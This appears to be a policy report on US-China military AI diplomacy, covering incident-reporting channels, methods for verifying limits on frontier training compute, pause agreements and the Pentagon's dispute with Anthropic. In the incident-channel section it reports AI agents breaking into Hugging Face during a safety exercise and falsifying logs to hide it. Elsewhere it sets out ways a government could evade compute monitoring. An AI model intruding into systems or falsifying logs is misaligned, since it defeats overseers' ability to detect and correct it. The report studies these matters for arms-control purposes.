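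China does sometimes take calls from American military leaders. In October 2020 and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and Milley told Li that none was coming. China may have taken these calls because it wanted the reassurance.

Contacts have grown again. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because of disagreements within the US administration. The meetings are a good sign, but the channels also existed on paper in 2022.

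### The AI agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first official US-Chinese talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

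That November Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a "valuable first step". The statement is not binding, and it covers only the last decision in a long process. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries more about AI that shapes what leaders believe before they decide. Software that sorts intelligence for an ordinary military operation might contribute to a false picture of an attack, and a president with minutes to decide may not know that AI was involved. An order to launch based on that picture would still comply with the statement, because a human would give it.

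The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model changed this in the spring of 2026. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November.

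It is unclear whether that exchange took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date as 27 November, but news coverage through early December does not confirm that officials met then. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Bessent's wording also does not define "major", so it is unclear whether a drone may fire on its own in a small clash.

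### Lonergan's case for modest expectations

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, by whether it helps each side understand the other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. She would not judge it as arms control, because it does not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and has no provisions for verification or enforcement. In her view, both governments want AI's military advantages but fear its dangers. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

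Lonergan's standard is fairer than asking whether a hotline ended an arms race, but it could become too easy to satisfy, since officials can describe almost any meeting as building confidence. The Cold War record suggests a stricter test, which is whether both sides use the channel when one of them is angry or embarrassed.

Economic officials set up the AI channel within trade negotiations, so a quarrel over trade or chips could interrupt it, a weakness the naval talks did not have. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China's economic officials may have more freedom to talk than its military officers, and may know more about AI companies.

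### What counts as an AI incident, and who learns of it first

The 1972 agreement worked partly because both navies could recognise an incident. Its AI counterpart does not yet define one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several thresholds for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would start with AI agents that enter computer systems in either country without permission. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate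 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more reports, mostly of minor incidents, but would give officials practice, whereas Chan's might leave the channel unused until a disaster.

It would be sensible to have both an urgent call for when an AI system may be harming the other country or interfering with its nuclear command, and a regular exchange about smaller incidents and near misses. The hotline and the navies' yearly meetings served much the same two purposes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

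The channel works badly for deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government will not report its own attack and may falsely call it an accident. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If the United States would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, but also a false one after 30 percent of attacks, a warning raises the probability that this was an accident only to 75 percent. If the warning includes information that helps China remove the agent, the United States might send it after only 3 percent of attacks, and the probability rises to about 97 percent. The most useful message would therefore help the other side stop the damage, even if it revealed some American secrets.

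A naval captain reported a collision to his own navy, which then dealt with the other navy. With AI, the developer or the victim will usually know first, and the government may find out days later or not at all. Triolo therefore thinks both governments must first require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Chinese AI expert Gong Ke has suggested mandatory reporting like that in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

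Six companies that signed an AI accord with the US administration agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies' controls should ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures should help companies notice incidents, but Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents the companies report. If someone downloads a published model and runs it privately, the developer may never know what it did.

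A good measure of the channel's success would be the share of incidents affecting both countries that one government reported before the other learned of them elsewhere. If ten such incidents eventually became public and the channel had carried prompt warnings of eight, it would be working well. The number of messages would be a poor measure, because a quiet year could mean few incidents or much concealment. Officials could also publish how quickly each side answered test messages, without revealing the contents of real ones. The hardest test would come during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, when Beijing might not answer and Washington might not admit that an American model caused the damage.

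## Whether limits on AI could be checked as limits on missiles were

A treaty limiting frontier AI would need inspectors, unlike a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the United States nor China is likely to slow its developers unless it can tell whether the other has done the same. The nuclear powers could check limits on some weapons but not others, largely for physical reasons.

### What made nuclear limits checkable

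In 1972 only two countries had large missile forces, and satellites could count their silos, which were big and fixed in place. Bomb material is scarce, and inspectors can measure it and compare the amount with a plant's records.

| | Missiles and bomb material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | A few governments | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, and the cloud firms that rent out chips |
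| Visibility | Silos are large and fixed, though some countries have hidden enrichment plants | Data centres are large, but look much the same whatever the chips are doing |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, which few factories can make but which companies buy by the million |
| Peaceful uses of the same equipment | None for a silo, electricity for an enrichment plant | Nearly everything people do with AI |
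| Copying | Every new weapon needs more material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Amount needed | Has hardly changed for inspectors' purposes since the 1970s | Falls as training methods improve |

Limits on AI are easiest to check while a developer is training a model, because training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Once training ends, the model is a set of files. An inspector who arrives a year late can still count a missile silo, but may find no trace of a model that someone has copied elsewhere.

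Daley places AI between missiles and biotechnology, using work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply a technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to check because they are clearly military and separate from ordinary industry. Biotechnology is hard to check because it is embedded in industry and the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but its chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

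The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that American and Chinese policy statements of July 2025 both treated AI as a class of weapons that governments could count and cap. It says the real contest is over chips, factories, energy and skilled people, and that arms control was never designed for such a contest. This objection is stronger against counting AI systems than against counting chips, since nuclear inspectors also monitor a largely civilian industry.

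Even for nuclear material, the checks sometimes failed. Until 1991 international inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons work, some of it at a complex they were visiting. A treaty on AI would have the same trouble with undeclared data centres.

### Vermeer's three scenarios

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none of them fits all of AI. The right model depends on how much a given kind of AI costs to build, how dangerous it is and whether it leaves something physical to control. Vermeer describes three scenarios:

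1. If AI is expensive, dangerous and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency could work. It would have to share AI's benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own.
2. If AI poses little danger, governments can leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as they did with the internet.
3. If AI is dangerous but cheap, governments may do better to work with researchers on common rules, as they did with genetic engineering.

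The third approach has a mixed record. In the 1970s biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. They were a small group who agreed about the danger, and nearly all of them complied. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite rules and public warnings against doing so. Colleagues who knew about the work had not stopped it.

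Vermeer also thinks a nuclear-style system would need wide agreement that AI is dangerous, and in 2024 he found descriptions of an AI catastrophe much vaguer than those of nuclear war. The hacking abilities of the models released in 2026 have made at least one danger more concrete. But an ability can move from the first scenario to the third as it becomes cheaper, so an inspection system that suits AI now may not suit it for long.

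### Six ways to check on AI development

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what an inspection system for the first scenario would involve. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out most companies and all home computers. Owners would declare their chips and what they had used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

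1. The declared work happened as described.
2. It complied with the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
3. The known data centres did no other large piece of work.
4. There were no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check limits on AI, which they call layers. The table gives the state of each in July 2025.

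| Layer | What it observes | How a cheat might evade it | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data each chip ran | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or plant one at the factory | Security designs that both sides have examined, built into the leading chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encrypt the data, or use connections the tap cannot reach | The taps, redesigned networking equipment and a way to match the data to the declared work |
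| Sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Hide a small job within the margin of error, or fake the training records | Sensors, tamper-proof cases and better estimates of how much power a job should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Use a few loyal, closely watched people | Legal protection, rewards and regular private contact with inspectors |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what employees say | Choose people who lie well | Agreed limits on the questions |
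| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Keep good secrecy | Little that is new, but countries without strong agencies must rely on others |

The chip features would reveal the most about what the chips had done, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to many existing chips, but precise checks might require one device per chip, or millions in total.

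As well as using the sensors, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trusted, to see whether they got the same results. They would also compare the power the data centre had used with the power the declared work should have needed. To protect the developer's secrets, the two sides could share control of the inspectors' computers. The inspecting country would supply and operate them, and the inspected country would control everything that left the room, perhaps allowing out only a "yes" or "no". The X-ray machine at Votkinsk served a similar purpose.

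Taps and sensors can't find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and checking a random sample along the way. Chips already sold are a problem because nobody tracked them this way. Satellite pictures may help, but a determined government could put a data centre underground or inside another kind of building.

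A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching false declarations but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat will build the data centre, and the chance of catching it will be 20 percent. Using several methods of detection can raise that chance. Six independent methods, each with a 30 percent chance of finding the data centre, would together have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁶). But the methods are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that runs a secret site with a small, loyal staff weakens whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign intelligence all at once.

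The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a secret project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but a government planning to cheat could remove this training.

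Very little money had gone into the missing technology. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for a wider group of approaches in 2025. Vela had received more than that in fiscal year 1961 alone, when a dollar bought roughly ten times as much.

### Training capable models with less compute

The scheme assumes that building a dangerous model takes thousands of chips. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that it was falling to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

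On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That number was the main reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and a treaty that used it would have missed those models.

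Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same result would take about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues propose to inspect. Newer chips are faster, so the real numbers would be lower still.

This is strong evidence against a fixed limit on the size of a training run. It is weaker evidence against limiting compute altogether, because Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which need chips. Limiting all the compute a developer uses could therefore slow the search for better methods, whereas limiting only the largest training run might encourage it. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually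 been too high. If so, outsiders could not rely on their own estimates to enforce a threshold and would need audited figures.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chip sales and licences for large users. It would lower the compute threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. That would keep the rule aimed at the same abilities, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection, eventually including those at universities and ordinary businesses.

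Baker and colleagues accept that no inspection system can hold back a given AI ability for ever. They would use inspections to watch the most advanced models and give defenders time to prepare before the same abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production and the experiments that use the most computing power, at a much higher cost to the industry.

### How long an agreement could last

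*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, it has less left to pick up, so if the leader stopped and the follower did not, catching up would take about 12 months instead of six.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower's research could go twice as fast after a year. The later the follower begins to cheat, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the gap between their models stays the same. The leader has 12 months if the follower cheats from the first day, 8.6 months if the follower waits until month 12, and 5.7 months if it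 waits until month 24.

Gan then works out when both countries would still comply. In the main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other finds out in time, both race and the cheater gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent (0.7 ÷ 2.2).

Suppose inspectors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so a shorter window requires a higher *m* for the same chance. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The loss reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

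| Assumption changed | Last month in which both would still comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which would run past every date in the table. But those dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the group's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Early in the pause, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught cheating.

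The dates are less convincing than the general result that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate, even when everyone obeys it. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would prevent this in Gan's model. Two other assumptions matter. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the information it reveals, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Gan also treats falling behind a rival, even briefly, as a serious loss. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after the pause ends.

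Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement should end. The earlier treaties Finke reviews, including START I, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. None defines what would show that its limits were no longer needed. This is a serious gap for AI, because keeping a limit longer than needed would deprive people of large benefits.

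Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by whether they track the danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties used them. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. If the condition is an absence of AI accidents, there might be none only because the limit was working, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts do not yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

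Finke therefore recommends limiting the compute used in training for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. This provision is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

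Finke's plan would let AI continue to improve through better methods, so it requires less of governments than Gan's pause. But it limits training runs, not the number of chips, so a country could obey it for years while accumulating the chips to exceed the limit quickly. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because other countries get a warning without having to detect anything.

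### Daley's three warnings

Daley applies the idea of verification to a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, and both might want the agreement if they mainly feared being surprised. But a country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign.

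Daley first warns that Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to data centres. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts reveal how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis and how its best laboratory works.

Second, better monitoring can also mean better spying. AI can combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. Better software can also re-analyse stored reports years later, so a government has to consider what its data might reveal in the future as well as now.

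The third concerns how much doubt governments will accept. During the test-ban talks, American opponents of a complete ban pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be on a large scale, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the treaty.

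Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents use the doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. The test-ban talks support this account, but the INF Treaty shows that a change of political aims can break the cycle.

Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that a country can check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks from monitoring in six narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work against a major intelligence service across a whole treaty, and no design can stop such a service from using its other sources.

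### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats, whereas Baker and colleagues rely on agreement. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that a country rushing to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it would either lose control of the system, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control, which would let it dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres.

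"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Separately, it recommends tracking chips as governments track uranium, to keep them from terrorists and hostile small states.

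This approach is attractive because it does not need a treaty. The threat could also work without being carried out, and a covert cyberattack on a training run would kill nobody. But a country would still have to know when a rival is getting close, which is much the same problem inspectors face. A false alarm would also be more dangerous than one from an inspector, because it could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country rather than an argument.

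The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before any attack, based on a guess about what a rival intends. There is no obvious line between an ambitious commercial model and a bid for dominance. A government that expects its rival to finish soon, or to move its chips underground, has a reason to strike quickly, and that pressure makes a crisis unstable.

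In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put far more people and money into secret work on enriching uranium. AI development would be harder to stop by attack, because developers can keep copies of a partly trained model in several places. Gan's agreement also depends on a threat, but only to resume development, which a government could do without starting a war.

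### Tests of whether verification can work

Governments could find out a good deal about verification before they negotiate. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best available attackers try to defeat the equipment, and manufacturing it only afterwards. Several trials would be especially useful:

1. A chip owner secretly moves a few thousand chips out of a tracked stock, and inspectors try to work out how many are missing and where they went.
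2. A team trains an undeclared model in a declared data centre and fakes the records, while inspectors watch through taps and sensors.
3. Another team receives everything the inspectors collected and tries to reconstruct the developer's methods and plans.
4. Researchers try to match the abilities of a restricted model while staying below the compute limit.

The results would need to be quantitative. If inspectors caught all of 29 hidden training runs, for example, one could be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 90 percent of similar ones. Inspectors would also have to detect violations fast enough to leave time for a response. A system that takes ten months to detect a secret programme may be adequate at the start of Gan's pause but useless a year later.

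Governments may want much more certainty than Gan's calculation requires. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Inspectors would need nearly eight times as many findings per month to reduce its chance of success to one in 20, even with a 12-month window. Both countries would then accept monitoring only if it cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes.

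The third trial may be the hardest to pass, because data that seemed harmless when the inspectors collected it could cause a failure. The fourth would have to be repeated often, since a limit that held one year might fail the next.

Before the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the treaty later used. AI is changing too quickly for such a long effort, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, which each country could begin separately or through unofficial contacts. The two governments could also agree beforehand on what detection rate, delay and leakage they would accept. Opponents would then find it harder to raise the standard each time the equipment improved, and a refusal to name any acceptable figure would suggest that the obstacle was political.

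## Whether a defence department can restrain a technology owned by companies

A treaty on AI would bind governments, but companies build nearly all frontier AI, so the US government would also have to make its own companies comply. It hardly had this problem with nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of the country's bomb material and the plants that produced it in quantity. The act also banned private patents on weapons and made information about building them secret, including anything a private scientist worked out alone.

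Companies and universities did much of the work on US nuclear weapons. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford and the University of California ran Los Alamos, but both worked under contract on government property. In 1954 Congress let companies build power reactors under licence but kept nuclear weapons a government monopoly.

Frontier AI began in private companies. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Department of Defense is one customer among many, and most of the people who understand the models work for the companies. Only some of the older tools of restraint depended on government ownership.

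| Tool | Did it need government ownership? | Position with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks on weapons | Yes. Kennedy could hold back American weapons until plans for the locks were under way | The government can set terms only for the models it buys |
| Ending the biological programme | Yes. The Army owned the laboratory, plant and stockpile | A president would need new legal powers to stop a company |
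| Secrecy about designs | Largely. The 1946 act covered private research too, but few people worked outside the government's programme | Companies sell access to models, and their staff change jobs |
| Detecting foreign tests | No | The government could pay for research on monitoring chips |
| Reporting software flaws | No. Vendors own the software and repair it | The system already exists |

Owning nuclear weapons technology allowed the US government to restrain it, but did not make the government want to. The American stockpile kept growing under the government's monopoly until 1967.

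### Limits the department set on itself

The department can decide how its own forces use AI, whoever makes it. In November 2012 it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The directive allows these weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before development and again before troops receive the weapon. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

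A January 2023 revision of the directive kept this structure, added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to support the reviews. The directive was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the department cited it. Congress has required the department to report which autonomous weapons it approves and any changes to the directive, but a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

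In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to check that military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. The first draft called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left this out.

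In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) counts sixty endorsements of the declaration and treats it as current. He ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive, and he also argues that militaries have a reason to restrain themselves, because people tend to trust a new technology too much early on, when it is least reliable. A country confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has less reason to risk using AI in its nuclear forces.

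This may explain why, as Scharre and Depp report, the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI a low priority. It has focused more on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used AI in intelligence and planning for operations in Iran. Much of this falls outside the directive, which covers weapons but not software that helps people decide what to attack.

### The dispute with Anthropic

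On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this requirement led to the department's break with Anthropic.

The department had been using Anthropic's Claude models for some time. It had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but refused to drop the two that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

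Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that surveillance law, written before AI, did not address what AI made possible, so a promise to obey the law would give Americans little protection against new kinds of surveillance. He offered to help the department change suppliers if it wanted a model without these limits.

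The department mainly argued that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could change its models' safeguards and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

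On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential.

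Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The NSA still kept working with it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had punished the company for criticising its views on AI and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, and the company could not enforce them inside the department's systems.

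On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority relied on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good motives but thought motives irrelevant. They reasoned that even without a back door, the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot keep using an old version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

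The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

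The department is right that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of software they depend on. These concerns justify choosing another supplier, which everyone agreed the department could do, but they don't justify barring contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

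The department's agreement with OpenAI also weakens its case. OpenAI's contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department was evidently willing to accept limits on these uses, so the quarrel was probably more about who would interpret them. The wording OpenAI published in early 2026 prohibited its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. The department could therefore narrow that limit by changing its policy.

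In the post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI researcher Barak (2026) puts more faith in technical safeguards and on-site company engineers than in the contract's wording. Readers replied that mass surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis, and that OpenAI might not be able to see what users did in a classified system. They were right to worry, because surveillance is harder for a safeguard to recognise than a request for a weapon recipe. A search through millions of purchase records may look harmless one query at a time.

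In this dispute an outsider proposed the restraint and the department resisted it, as Schlosser would expect. But the same department had strengthened its review of autonomous weapons three years earlier. Its position depended heavily on what the secretary wanted, as it had with Laird and biological weapons.

### What the government can require of companies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit their most capable models for review. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. According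 to PBS, Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

The Commerce Department already tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that this testing also covers biological and chemical weapons. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never qualify for the NSA's review. That review also concerns release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months before anyone in government saw it. And the NSA has an interest of its own, since it uses AI models and collects the software flaws they find.

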